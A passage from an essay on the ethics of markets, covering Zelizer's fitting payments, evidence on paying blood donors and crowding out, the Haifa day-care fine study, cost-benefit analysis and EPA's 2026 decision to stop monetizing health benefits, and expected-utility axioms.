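The care that people take over boundaries gives critics of markets a narrower version of the corruption objection, on which some payments are wrong for some relationships. If an American husband leaves $100 on the bedside table after sex, his wife will probably be insulted, even though they share a bank account, because the payment belongs to a different relationship. Brennan and Jaworski are right that the convention could have been different, but a husband who ignores the one he lives under still wrongs his wife. This objection hardly applies to a kidney sold to a stranger, since buyer and seller have no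 relationship for the payment to damage.

### Whose norms?

A payment can fit a relationship perfectly by local standards and still be unjust. The Louisiana judges carefully matched gifts to relationships, and decided that Patsy could keep nothing. Zelizer plainly thinks the decision was wrong, but the idea of a fitting payment does not explain why. Walzer had the same difficulty with caste. Zelizer says her book is mainly descriptive, apart from occasional judgements about inequalities of gender, class and race, and that reformers need accurate descriptions. That is reasonable for a sociologist, but it means her work cannot by itself settle which payments the law should allow.

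Fourcade (2012), in *The Moral Sociology of Viviana Zelizer*, asks where people learn which payments are fitting, and finds Zelizer often silent about the ones that go wrong. Fourcade adds that forms of payment rank people as well as distinguish them. The different ways men pay wives, mistresses and prostitutes help maintain a particular order between the sexes. The housewife's allowance, for example, suited marriage as most people then understood it and left the husband in charge.

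Such norms can hide unpaid care. If everyone agrees that a daughter nurses her father out of love, her brother may inherit half the estate while she bears the whole burden of the nursing. *Intimacy and economic exchange* (2005), an article in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the legal rules meant to keep intimate relationships special appear to deepen inequality for women and the poor. Paid carers can lose out similarly. Lazarus notes that families may fault them for being less attentive than a relative, even when they aren't paid for attention or conversation.

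The economist Nancy Folbre shares Zelizer's doubts about the "hostile worlds" view but is less optimistic about where markets are heading. In *Buying Care*, Folbre (2008) worries about children, the old, the sick and anyone else without money or skills of their own. Such people have little power to negotiate what a payment means.

The anthropologist Florence Weber, writing alongside Zelizer in *Twenty Years After The Social Meaning of Money*, thinks some people badly need places where calculation is forbidden, because the boundary protects them from exploitation. If she is right, the hostile worlds view could be false as a description of family life and still be useful as a rule. Its usefulness depends largely on whom it protects. A therapist who may not accept favours in place of a fee has one less way to exploit a patient, but when a court treats a wife's years of nursing as a gift, her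 husband's other heirs gain.

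## Whether payment drives out other motives

Zelizer describes families arguing about what a payment means, but her cases don't establish how often payment changes what people do. The British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss made the best-known claim that it does in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). He compared the United States, where most blood then came from paid donors, with Britain, where donors were unpaid. He thought payment made blood less safe, because donors who need the money have a reason to hide an illness or a drug habit. He also thought the American system wasted more blood and cost more to run. But his main objection was the moral one that a country that buys blood gives its citizens fewer chances to help strangers.

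People often credit Titmuss with a further prediction, that paying donors would reduce the supply of blood. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) say in *Incentivizing Blood Donation* that he did not predict this. Peter Jaworski, who wrote *Markets without Limits* with Jason Brennan, says in *The blood feud* (2025) that he did. Titmuss did cite a survey from the Soviet Union, taken after the authorities began rewarding donors. Only 72 percent said they would keep giving if the payments stopped, and only half said they would give as often. Some unpaid donors also stop giving, so these figures cannot show that payment was the cause without a similar group of donors who had never been paid.

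Titmuss still influenced policy. In 1975 the World Health Assembly urged countries to rely on unpaid blood donors, though by 2006 only 49 of 124 countries surveyed had made this their standard.

### Two effects of one payment

A payment can affect supply in two ways. It gives people a new reason to supply the good, and it may also weaken the reasons they already had. Economists call the second effect crowding out. If S is the amount supplied, p the payment, and m the strength of people's other motives, then

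dS/dp = ∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂m × dm/dp)

The first term is the direct effect of the money, which is normally positive. The second is the indirect effect through motivation. Crowding out means dm/dp is negative, but supply falls only if the indirect effect is larger than the direct one.

Suppose a blood service writes to 1,000 people and 100 of them give blood. The next year it offers $10. The payment brings in 30 people who would not otherwise have given, but 20 of the old donors stay away because giving no longer feels like a gift. The service now has 110 donors, so the payment looks like a success even though it drove 20 people away. If 40 had stayed away, the total would have fallen to 90 and the service would have noticed the loss. The service might also keep all 100 of its old donors while some of them came to think of the visit as a way to earn $10, and counting donors would not reveal that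 change.

A rise in supply therefore doesn't show that people kept their other motives. A fall shows that something outweighed the money, but it may not have been a loss of those motives.

### Paying for blood

Niza and colleagues looked for published experiments that offered one randomly chosen group a reward for giving blood and another group nothing. They found seven, from the United States, Switzerland and Sweden, with 93,328 participants and rewards worth between $3 and $15. The five with usable figures gave a combined odds ratio of 1.22, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.63. This means that if 10 people in 100 give blood without a reward, the best estimate is that 12 in 100 give with one, but the true figure could plausibly be from 9 to 15.

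Niza and colleagues conclude that rewards had no impact, and that Titmuss was right to call them inefficient because they add costs without adding blood. The confidence interval is too wide for so firm a conclusion, since it includes both a slight fall in donations and an increase of a half. It is better evidence against a large fall. One of the seven studies found that payment put off women but not men, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and larger studies did not find it again.

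The economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reached a more favourable view of rewards after studying nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and running their own experiment. According to their abstract, which Blattman quotes in *Markets in bloody everything*, rewards increased donations, larger rewards increased them more, and the share of ineligible donors did not rise. But many of the extra donors had left nearby drives that offered no reward, so a blood service that looked only at the drives with rewards would overestimate how much new blood it was getting.

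*Rewarding Altruism?*, which covers a Red Cross trial with nearly 100,000 people, found that rewards also led donors to bring others along. Donations dipped briefly after the offer ended, which the paper attributes to some donors having changed the date of a donation to collect the reward. On that explanation, the dip is not a sign of the lasting damage that Titmuss's Soviet survey hinted at.

*The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, compared rewards with information and social recognition as ways to attract blood donors in Argentina. Only the more valuable rewards brought in more donors, and the blood was just as safe. *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*, from the University of Toronto Mississauga, describes a wider review by Lacetera and his colleagues. In Italy, donors who got a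 paid day off work gave 40 percent more blood a year. A free cholesterol test was the only reward in the review that had no positive effect.

These results and those of Niza and colleagues conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. If larger rewards work better, rewards worth $3 to $15 should have a small effect that is difficult to detect. One trial had also offered three different rewards, and Niza and colleagues had to choose one, so they used the $5 reward for their main estimate. When they substituted the $10 and $15 rewards, the odds ratio rose to 1.33 and 1.85 respectively, though the intervals were wide and still consistent with no effect.

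Macis explains that so many people had expected payment to backfire because the early evidence came from uncontrolled studies, and later evidence from surveys and laboratory studies that asked people what they would do. In an Italian town, for instance, blood donors said they would stop giving if paid €10 in cash, but not if given a voucher of the same value. They may well have misjudged their own behaviour or wanted to look generous. But their answer also fits Zelizer's view that the form of a payment matters, and many of the successful trials are weaker evidence about cash because they used gift cards, coupons or time off.

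### Plasma and the people who still give

Plasma, the liquid part of blood, is the clearest case of payment raising supply. Jaworski reports that paid donors provide nearly 90 percent of the plasma used to make medicines, and the United States alone provides 67 percent. The five countries with a record of collecting enough for their own patients (the United States, Germany, Austria, Hungary and Czechia) all allow payment. An expert panel in Canada found that collecting large volumes from unpaid donors cost two to four times as much.

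Titmuss's worry about infection matters little now for plasma, because manufacturers treat it to remove or inactivate viruses. The worry matters more for whole blood used in transfusions. Niza and colleagues cite two reviews of observational studies that found more viruses in blood from paid donors, though such studies cannot separate the effect of payment itself from the effect of the kind of person it attracted.

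The figures for plasma show that the direct effect of money is large, but not how payment affects people who would have given for nothing. On Radin's domino theory, a price for blood would spoil the gift for them, and some might stop giving. One test is whether unpaid blood donations fall where companies pay for plasma.

*Is Paid Plasma Crowding Out Voluntary Blood Donations?*, from GISME, a research institute at Georgetown University, reports no significant crowding out, though the effect varied from city to city. On average, 1,000 more plasma donations were associated with 80 to 100 more blood donations. This doesn't show that one caused the other, because a city that is growing or has many healthy young adults may produce more of both. Payment for plasma might also affect blood donors less than payment for blood itself. Still, if the domino theory were true of blood, blood donations should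 have fallen as plasma donations rose.

### A fine for late parents

The most famous evidence of crowding out comes from a study of a fine, not a payment. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child, and the contract did not mention any penalty.

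For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) for each child whom a parent collected more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, and the count went on for four more weeks. Averaging the figures for each centre gives these results:

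| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose in all six centres and stayed high after the fine ended, but most parents still came on time. A centre with 34 children has roughly 170 collections in a five-day week, so the share of late collections rose from about 5 percent to 11 percent.

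The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In remarks quoted on Econlib in 2005, he said that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he had not been allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, then repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks, and the managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose when the fine was introduced and did not fall when it ended. This time the researchers had figures for each family, and the increase was largest among families that had often been late before.

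Other researchers have found the opposite. In January 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, began fining parents who were late to collect children from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d’une sanction* that late collections fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The study had no comparison group, so part of the fall may have had other causes.

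Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people in an online survey (*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, 2019). Respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness did not shift as Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation suggests it should. Like surveys about blood, this one is weaker evidence than the field studies, because people who imagine a fine may think first of the money and discover only when they are running late that they no longer feel guilty.

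### What the fine told parents

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. On the first, parents saw a teacher's waiting with their child as a favour, and people try not to accept too many favours. The fine turned the extra time into something for sale, so parents bought as much as they found convenient. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed. They admit that using three norms to explain three facts is not very economical.

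The other explanation does not assume that anyone's motives changed. Before the fine, parents did not know what the centre would do if they were late too often, and it might have expelled their child. Once the fine was introduced, they could infer that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, which was less than a babysitter earned in an hour. Even a completely selfish parent would then come late more often, and would have no reason to stop when the fine ended, because the centre had already shown that it was lenient.

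A parent who does care about the teachers could respond in much the same way, because she may take a small fine as a sign that lateness is a small nuisance. If she had imagined a teacher missing her bus, she might be relieved to see the notice about the fine. She is as considerate as before but now believes that lateness does less harm than she had thought, and she may well be wrong.

Another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini has the same ambiguity. They paid people 60 shekels to take part and gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. Some were promised nothing more, and others 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The people offered 0.1 shekels did worse than every other group, including those offered nothing extra. Perhaps the tiny payment made them see the test as a badly paid job rather than a duty. But they could also infer from it that the researchers valued a correct answer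 at only about three cents.

The family figures from the second study do not settle the question either. Parents who were already often late changed the most. If the fine had destroyed a sense of duty, punctual parents might have changed more, since they presumably had the most of it to lose. But the parents who were often late probably also had the most use for an extra half hour, so they would gain most from either a clear conscience or a lower risk of punishment.

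To separate the explanations, a researcher would need to change what parents believe without changing the fine, for instance by telling half of them that repeated lateness could lead to expulsion. The town of Asnières did something like this but changed several other things at the same time. It consulted parents before introducing the fine and told them the reason was the trouble that lateness caused staff. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Selfish parents would respond to the threat of exclusion, and considerate ones to the trouble they caused staff. Nobody can tell from the totals which mattered more, though a town that only wants parents to arrive on time may not need to know.

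### Consent to a nuclear waste site

A payment can also suggest that something is worse than people had thought. In 1997 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee published surveys of Swiss residents who might have had to live near a nuclear waste site. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) gives the figures. In a survey of 305 residents, 50.8 percent were willing to accept the site without compensation, but only 24.6 percent were willing when offered money. In another survey, of 206 residents, the share willing to accept it fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent. The size of the offer made no difference.

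In terms of the equation above, this is a rare case where the indirect effect is clearly larger than the direct one. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attribute it to a loss of civic spirit. They argue that residents had been willing to accept the site because the country needed one somewhere, but once they were offered money, they considered whether the deal was good for them.

There are at least two other ways to explain the fall. The offer may have made the site seem more dangerous, since people may assume that nobody would offer them thousands of dollars to live near something harmless. They may also have refused in the hope of a better offer. Residents could have refused for either reason without becoming any less public-spirited. However, the amount offered made no difference, which counts somewhat against both explanations. A larger offer should have been more alarming to people who read it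 as a warning, and more acceptable to people who were bargaining.

The residents were also answering a survey rather than accepting an actual site. Hypothetical questions gave too pessimistic a picture of paid blood donation, and they may have done so here. But consent to a waste site is partly a political opinion, and surveys are better suited to finding out people's opinions than to predicting whether they will give blood.

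### Do markets erode morals?

Each of these studies concerns one payment for one kind of act. Critics of markets often fear more broadly that buying and selling makes people care less about the harm they do. Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this in a 2013 experiment with mice.

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir 2020) describes an experiment by Falk and Szech in which participants watched a video of mice slowly suffocating in gas. The mice at stake were left over from animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them, but the experimenters bought and looked after any that participants saved. In one group, each person chose once between €10 and the life of a mouse, and 57 of 124 (46 percent) took the money. In another, which played ten rounds, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of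 the 36 sellers, 26 (72 percent) were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

Bartling and colleagues noticed that the people in the market had bargained and had also faced the choice ten times, while the other group had faced it only once. So they ran four versions of the experiment in Zurich, with and without bargaining, and with one round or ten. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Participants could take up to 20 francs for themselves, but then the patient got nothing. In a separate group, 61 of 62 people thought that most others would call taking the money socially inappropriate, so the choice was clearly a moral one. The table shows how many participants would take 10 francs or less.

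| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without bargaining | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| With bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one gives almost exactly Falk and Szech's result. But bargaining made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same, so the gap came from repetition.

Part of the effect of repetition comes from how both teams counted. They classified people by the lowest price they would accept in any round, so someone who refused nine times and gave in once counted as giving in. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the figures for ten rounds fell to about 57 percent, both with and without bargaining, which is still higher than 41 percent. Among the people who did not bargain, more than half changed their price at least once, and their most generous choices were about as generous as those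 of people who chose only once. Perhaps doing the right thing in one round made them feel entitled to take the money in another.

Bartling and colleagues say they have not shown markets to be harmless. They also cite research across many societies in which people more used to markets showed more concern for fairness, though that is a correlation. Their experiment is also limited as a test of commodification, because all four groups could take money in return for letting a patient go untreated, so everybody had to put a price on the operation. The experiment compares two ways of offering a price and has no group without one. Haggling between two strangers is also not much of a market by Satz's standard, which requires enough exchanges for prices to form. Anderson feared that a society's attitudes would change over years of living with a market, which a laboratory session of an hour and a half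 cannot test.

### Lower supply, worse motives and a changed good

Whether payment reduces the supply of blood has little bearing on the corruption objection. If payment did reduce the supply, that would be a strong reason not to pay donors, even for someone who sees nothing degrading in the sale, because patients need blood. But someone who finds the sale degrading would still object if payment doubled the supply. The field trials therefore remove a practical argument against paying donors but leave Titmuss's moral argument largely unaffected.

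Changes in motive are closer to what Sandel and Anderson have in mind, but they are harder to observe. One method is to stop the payment and see how people behave when only their other motives remain. Niza and colleagues knew of no blood study that had followed donors after payment stopped. The Haifa centres did stop the fine, and lateness stayed high, as it would if parents had lost a motive to be on time. But the parents would also have remembered what they had learned about the centres' leniency, which could explain the lateness too.

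Even if payment were proven to change donors' motives, that would be a loss only if the old motive was worth keeping. Jaworski argues that it is not worth much in the case of plasma. If scientists invented a perfect substitute for blood, he says, every country would close its collection centres, and no one would keep them open just so that people could go on being generous. He concludes that the purpose of collecting blood is to treat patients, which takes priority over donors' motives. The example shows that altruism is not a sufficient reason to collect blood, but altruism might still count in choosing between two systems that would each supply enough. Few countries currently have that choice for plasma, though, and leaving patients without medicine is a serious harm to accept for the sake of donors' good intentions.

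Safe blood is the same good for the patient whatever the donor's motive. Late collection is a better case for the corruption objection, if the explanation in terms of favours is correct. Before the fine, a parent stuck in traffic received a kindness, and could apologise and thank the teacher. The fine turned that kindness into a service charged on the monthly bill, which changed the good itself, much as a tip changed the relationship between the Oxford tutor and his student. The teachers were also worse off, because they waited with more children than before and the owners kept the fines. Sharing the money with the teachers would partly answer this complaint about fairness, but it would not restore the favour.

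Consent to a waste site may change in a similar way. If the government wants to know whether residents think their valley is a reasonable place for the country's waste, offering money gives them an unrelated reason to say yes. Every household might accept a large enough offer without the government learning whether they think the site is reasonable, just as bought votes do not show which candidate people prefer. But residents near the site also bear a risk on everyone else's behalf, and it seems unfair to give them nothing for it. A government could ask for consent first and decide on compensation afterwards, though this would work only until people in other towns came to expect the money.

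## Whether cost-benefit analysis turns lives and nature into commodities

A government choosing a waste site may put a price on the risk without offering the neighbours any money. It does this through cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the good and bad effects of a policy in dollars and compares the totals. Some of these effects are deaths, or damage to lakes or forests that nobody intends to sell. The dollar figures for them are called shadow prices, and analysts estimate them in two quite different ways.

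### What people would pay for a little more safety

EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a set of questions and answers from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives an example of the first method. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. On average there would be one death fewer among them. If they would pay $100 each for this, they would pay $10 million together. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life:

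value of a statistical life = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

The life is "statistical" because nobody knows whose death the policy will prevent. The figure applies only to small changes in risk, so it does not measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death or accept in return for dying. A woman who would pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 might give everything she owns to remove a risk of 1 in 2, and perhaps no sum would persuade her to die tomorrow.

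The EPA recommends valuing each death avoided at $7.4 million in 2006 prices, updated to the year of the analysis, whatever the age or income of the people affected. Of the 26 studies behind this figure, 21 used wage data. If a job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $740 a year more than a similar but safer job, workers are in effect accepting $7.4 million per expected death.

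### What the last dollar buys

The second method starts from a budget. Suppose a clinic has $2 million and wants to gain as many years of life for its patients as it can. One treatment costs $20,000 per life-year gained, but so few patients need it that it can gain only 50 life-years. Another costs $50,000 per life-year and can gain as many as the clinic can afford. The clinic spends $1 million on the first treatment and the other $1 million on the second, which gains 20 life-years. The shadow price of a life-year is $50,000, because that is the rate at which the last of the budget gained life-years, even though the clinic sold nothing.

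A Lagrange multiplier measures the extra benefit from slightly loosening a limit, which here is the budget. Another $50,000 would gain one more life-year, so the multiplier is 1/50,000 of a life-year per dollar, and its inverse is the shadow price, $50,000 per life-year. If the clinic had only $800,000, it would spend everything on the cheaper treatment, and the shadow price would be $20,000, though the patients' lives would be worth just as much as before. The shadow price depends on how much money the clinic has and what it can do with it.

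The clinic can use the figure to compare proposals. If a new scanner would gain life-years at $80,000 each, other patients would lose 1.6 life-years for each one it gained. The clinic doesn't have to ask patients what they would pay, so their wealth doesn't affect the comparison.

### Consumers, citizens and reasons

Most critics have attacked the first method. Steven Kelman, a political scientist, argued in *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981) that people may want different things as citizens than as shoppers. The philosopher Mark Sagoff gave the example of Disney's plan in the 1960s to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few of his students expected to visit the valley if it stayed wild, and many more would have gone to the resort, but nearly all thought Disney should not build it. An economist who measured the demand for lift tickets would have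 counted the students in the resort's favour.

Economists can try to include such opinions by asking people what they would pay to protect a place or a species. Unlike the price of a purchase, the answers do not always rise with the amount protected. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They may have been expressing how much they cared about birds in general, roughly as Anderson would expect of people who have to state respect or admiration as a sum of money. Other surveys have found that people offer more for larger benefits, so the result may be partly due to how the questions were designed.

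Anderson had a similar complaint about wages. A father may take a dangerous job because he feels he owes it to his children to earn more, so his wage doesn't measure how much he minds the danger. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, adds that union workers receive much more than other workers for the same risk. If so, the studies partly measure bargaining power. The fairness objection applies here too, because a figure taken from poorly paid workers may undervalue everybody's safety.

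Willingness to pay also rises with income. Applying it strictly would mean putting a polluting factory in a poor district, where people would pay less to avoid it. EPA's uniform figure prevents this, but equality is not the only reason for using one. EPA (2024) states in its guidelines that the ideal figure would be based on the preferences of the people affected, but that analysts seldom have the time or money to study them.

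Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a lawyer, argue in *Priceless* (2004) that cost-benefit analysis hides moral and political choices inside technical calculations. Suppose one resident wants to save a marsh because it protects the town from floods, and another wants to drain it because he dislikes frogs. At a public meeting, neighbours could tell the second resident that his reason is a poor one. But if the first would pay $200 to save the marsh and the second $300 to drain it, the analyst records a net loss from saving it, and nobody has to respond to either resident's reasons.

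Kelman also thought that putting a price on a thing may lower its value in people's eyes, much as Radin later argued about market language. Studies of crowding out do not test this prediction about attitudes, since they involve actual payments and fines.

### Trade-offs that nobody can avoid

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, is the best-known defender of cost-benefit analysis. He argues that governments cannot avoid trading money against lives. If an agency adopts a rule that would cost $5 million per death avoided and rejects one that would cost $30 million, it implicitly values avoiding a death at somewhere between the two. An agency that never calculates these figures may spend heavily on one danger and neglect another that it could reduce cheaply.

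This argument strongly supports the second kind of shadow price but gives much less support to the first. The clinic's last life-year will inevitably have a cost, but the trade-off does not force the clinic to base decisions on what people would pay. It could instead treat everyone's life-years equally, or put children first. An implied price is also only inferred from what officials did. They may never have thought of lives in terms of money, so the price does not prove that they already do what Anderson objects to.

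Sunstein also defends willingness to pay on the ground that people should not have to buy safety at a price they would refuse. Suppose a law adds $100 a year to poor tenants' rent for a reduction in risk that they value at $40. The law might pass a cost-benefit test that uses a uniform figure based on richer people's choices, even though the tenants would rather keep the money. But whether willingness to pay is fair to the poor depends on who pays for the improvement. If a factory owner pays, the tenants gain from the higher figure.

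Defenders add that pricing a benefit can protect people whom officials might otherwise overlook. In 2012 the US Department of Justice analysed new standards to prevent rape in prisons. It estimated that they would cost about $470 million a year and pay for themselves if they spared roughly 1,700 of more than 200,000 annual victims. This method, called break-even analysis, is useful when nobody knows how well a rule will work. Radin would object to this calculation for the same reasons as to Posner's, but the department could believe that prisoners have a right to safety and use the calculation only to answer opponents who complained about the cost.

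### Unpriced deaths at EPA in 2026

Since the early 1980s, US presidents have required or encouraged agencies to analyse costs and benefits, though some laws forbid EPA to set standards on that basis. Fine particles (PM2.5) and ozone are air pollutants that shorten lives. In January 2026, in its analysis of new limits for gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". It will still estimate emissions, but it will not put a dollar value on their effects until it has more confidence in its models. It argued that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision.

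EPA still puts the costs in dollars. It expects the turbine rule to save operators $33.8 million to $87 million by 2032, and to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions in that year by 15 to 296 tons. Because the savings are in dollars and the emissions are in tons, readers cannot use these figures to compare the health effects with the savings.

*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a reply by economists at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, points out that for decades EPA had published ranges and confidence intervals alongside its best estimates. Costs are uncertain too, but the agency did not stop estimating them in dollars. These are good replies to the argument about precision, since a range is more informative than no number at all.

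EDF, the campaign group that published *Trump EPA Rule Places No Value on Americans’ Health and Well-Being*, made a stronger charge in February, when EPA repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. EDF said the agency was in effect giving death and disease no value by calling them too uncertain to estimate. An official can still read about asthma and give it a great deal of weight without a dollar figure, so an unpriced benefit counts as zero only if people decide by the dollar total. But when a government promotes a rule by the money it saves, that total tends to become the argument for the rule.

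The repeal of greenhouse gas limits on power plants shows how much can depend on whether health benefits are given a dollar value. According to The Buckeye Institute's *Public Comment on U.S. EPA's Proposed Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Standards* (2025), EPA first estimated that the repeal would leave the country $110 billion worse off, because it gave up $130 billion in health benefits. The institute, which supported the repeal, objected that this estimate assumed power plants could comply with a rule that EPA itself considered unworkable. In January, The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the wording about uncertain benefits would also apply to this repeal.

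When EPA completed most of the repeal in September, it estimated that the repeal would save up to $310 billion (EPA 2026). Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* calculated in November that the lost health benefits alone were worth more than twice EPA's savings. It also estimated that this repeal and the finished and proposed rollbacks for cars would together cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. If the lost benefits are still $130 billion, the repeal has a net benefit when only cost and health are counted, but on the later estimate it does not. To argue about which estimate is right, people need to see the figures and the assumptions behind them.

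Pricing health does not always favour regulation, though. According to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*, EPA estimated in 2024 that tighter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants would bring $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits, at a cost of $860 million. The agency adopted the limits anyway, so it evidently did not treat the dollar total as decisive. When it repealed them in 2026, it published the savings but, as The National Law Review reported, did not put a dollar value on the health effects.

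EPA has not adopted Kelman's or Anderson's view. It has not said that lives are beyond price, and it still recommends a value of $7.4 million per statistical life on its website. It has stopped putting a dollar value on the health effects but still counts the savings. A critic who wanted officials to give reasons would ask them to explain why the savings were worth the extra illness.

### Condemned for thinking about it

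Many people object to such trade-offs before anyone has calculated anything. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator called Robert. In one version, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on other needs such as equipment and doctors' salaries. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off because it sets something sacred against money. In the other, he had to choose between saving Johnny and saving another sick boy, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he made it only after long thought.

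People thought better of Robert if he took his time choosing between two boys. They thought worse of him if he took his time choosing between a boy and money, even if he ended up saving Johnny, as they wanted.

The experiment shows that people condemn the weighing itself as well as the result, but not that they are right to do so. The $1 million for equipment and doctors would presumably have helped other patients, some of whom might otherwise die, so the two versions may differ mainly in whether the reader can picture the people who lose. Tetlock also found that about 40 percent of people who rejected a market in organs relented when told that it was the only way to save lives and that the poor would be protected and helped. Their objections seem to have been answerable. The rest may have had better reasons or may only have been more stubborn, and we can't tell which from the share of people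 who relented.

The reaction has a sensible basis. If somebody offers you $10,000 to betray a friend, asking for a weekend to think it over shows that you would consider it, and friendship partly consists in not treating such offers as open questions. But Robert is a hospital administrator, not Johnny's friend or father. He is responsible for every patient in the hospital, including those who need the equipment, and he would be failing at his job if he never thought about them. People may be applying a good rule for friends to someone in a different role.

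Public offence at pricing lives still matters for policy, because officials who expect it have a reason to hide what they are doing. EPA once proposed replacing "value of a statistical life" with "value of mortality risk", partly because the old name suggested a mugger's demand for "your money or your life". Under the new name, $7.4 million per statistical life would become $7.40 for each one-in-a-million reduction in one person's risk of dying. The agency said the change would not affect the theory or the totals. It could therefore satisfy people who object to the name, but not critics who understand that the two figures are equivalent and object to the method.

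### Which objections apply when nothing is sold

Cost-benefit analysis prices a good without selling it, so there is no desperate seller and no buyer who takes the good away. A kidney seller in Chennai agreed to an operation, but nobody in the EPA example has agreed to die for $10 million, so Satz's worries about what a sale does to the seller do not apply directly. The claim that selling a good destroys it does not apply either, because valuing a lake does not make it less clean.

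A version of the fairness objection applies to willingness to pay. Poverty can lower the price that analysts put on safety, and strictly applying local prices would expose the poor to more pollution. Walzer wanted to block this kind of conversion of money into other goods. Using the same figure for everyone removes most of the problem, provided the poor do not also have to pay for the protection. The clinic's price of $50,000 avoids the problem entirely, though someone who thinks the rich should pay more tax may still object to the size of the budget.

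The corruption objection applies to pricing more fully than any other objection does, because Anderson's theory is about how people value things, and officials can value a forest like a consumer good without selling it. The objection's force depends on how officials use the price. If the price alone decides whether to protect the forest, the reasons for protecting it no longer count. But people can still decide that the forest is worth protecting, and say why, if the price is used only to show what other goods they would give up.

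A shadow price may also lead to a real one. An American developer who fills in a wetland can often make up for it by buying credits from a company that has restored another wetland elsewhere. The company is then selling nature at a market price, and a critic can ask whether the restored wetland replaces the lost one for the people who used to walk there.

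## Whether a single utility function gives every good a price

A clinic's fixed budget implies a price for a year of life. A person can have implied prices too, just by having consistent preferences. Economists often describe such a person with a scalar utility function, which gives each outcome a single number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Measuring friendship and money on the same scale does not imply that some amount of money must equal a friendship, although it does imply something close to that.

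### What the four axioms add

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such a function exists. They considered preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their four axioms, which in plain words are:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good.
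- Transitivity: someone who likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B comes between A and C in preference, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options does not reverse a preference between them.

Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order. At this stage utilities show only that order, so 1, 2 and 3 would do as well as 1, 2 and 1,000. Continuity lets us measure the gaps between outcomes. Suppose someone would most like a holiday in Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and thinks a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 0.75. Independence then makes the utility of any lottery the average of its prizes'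 utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A person who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising this average, called expected utility. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

Each axiom has critics. It is doubtful, for example, that a rational person must be able to rank teaching two more people to read against helping two more people live to sixty. A practical defence of transitivity is that someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay to trade A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up with what they started with, minus the payments.

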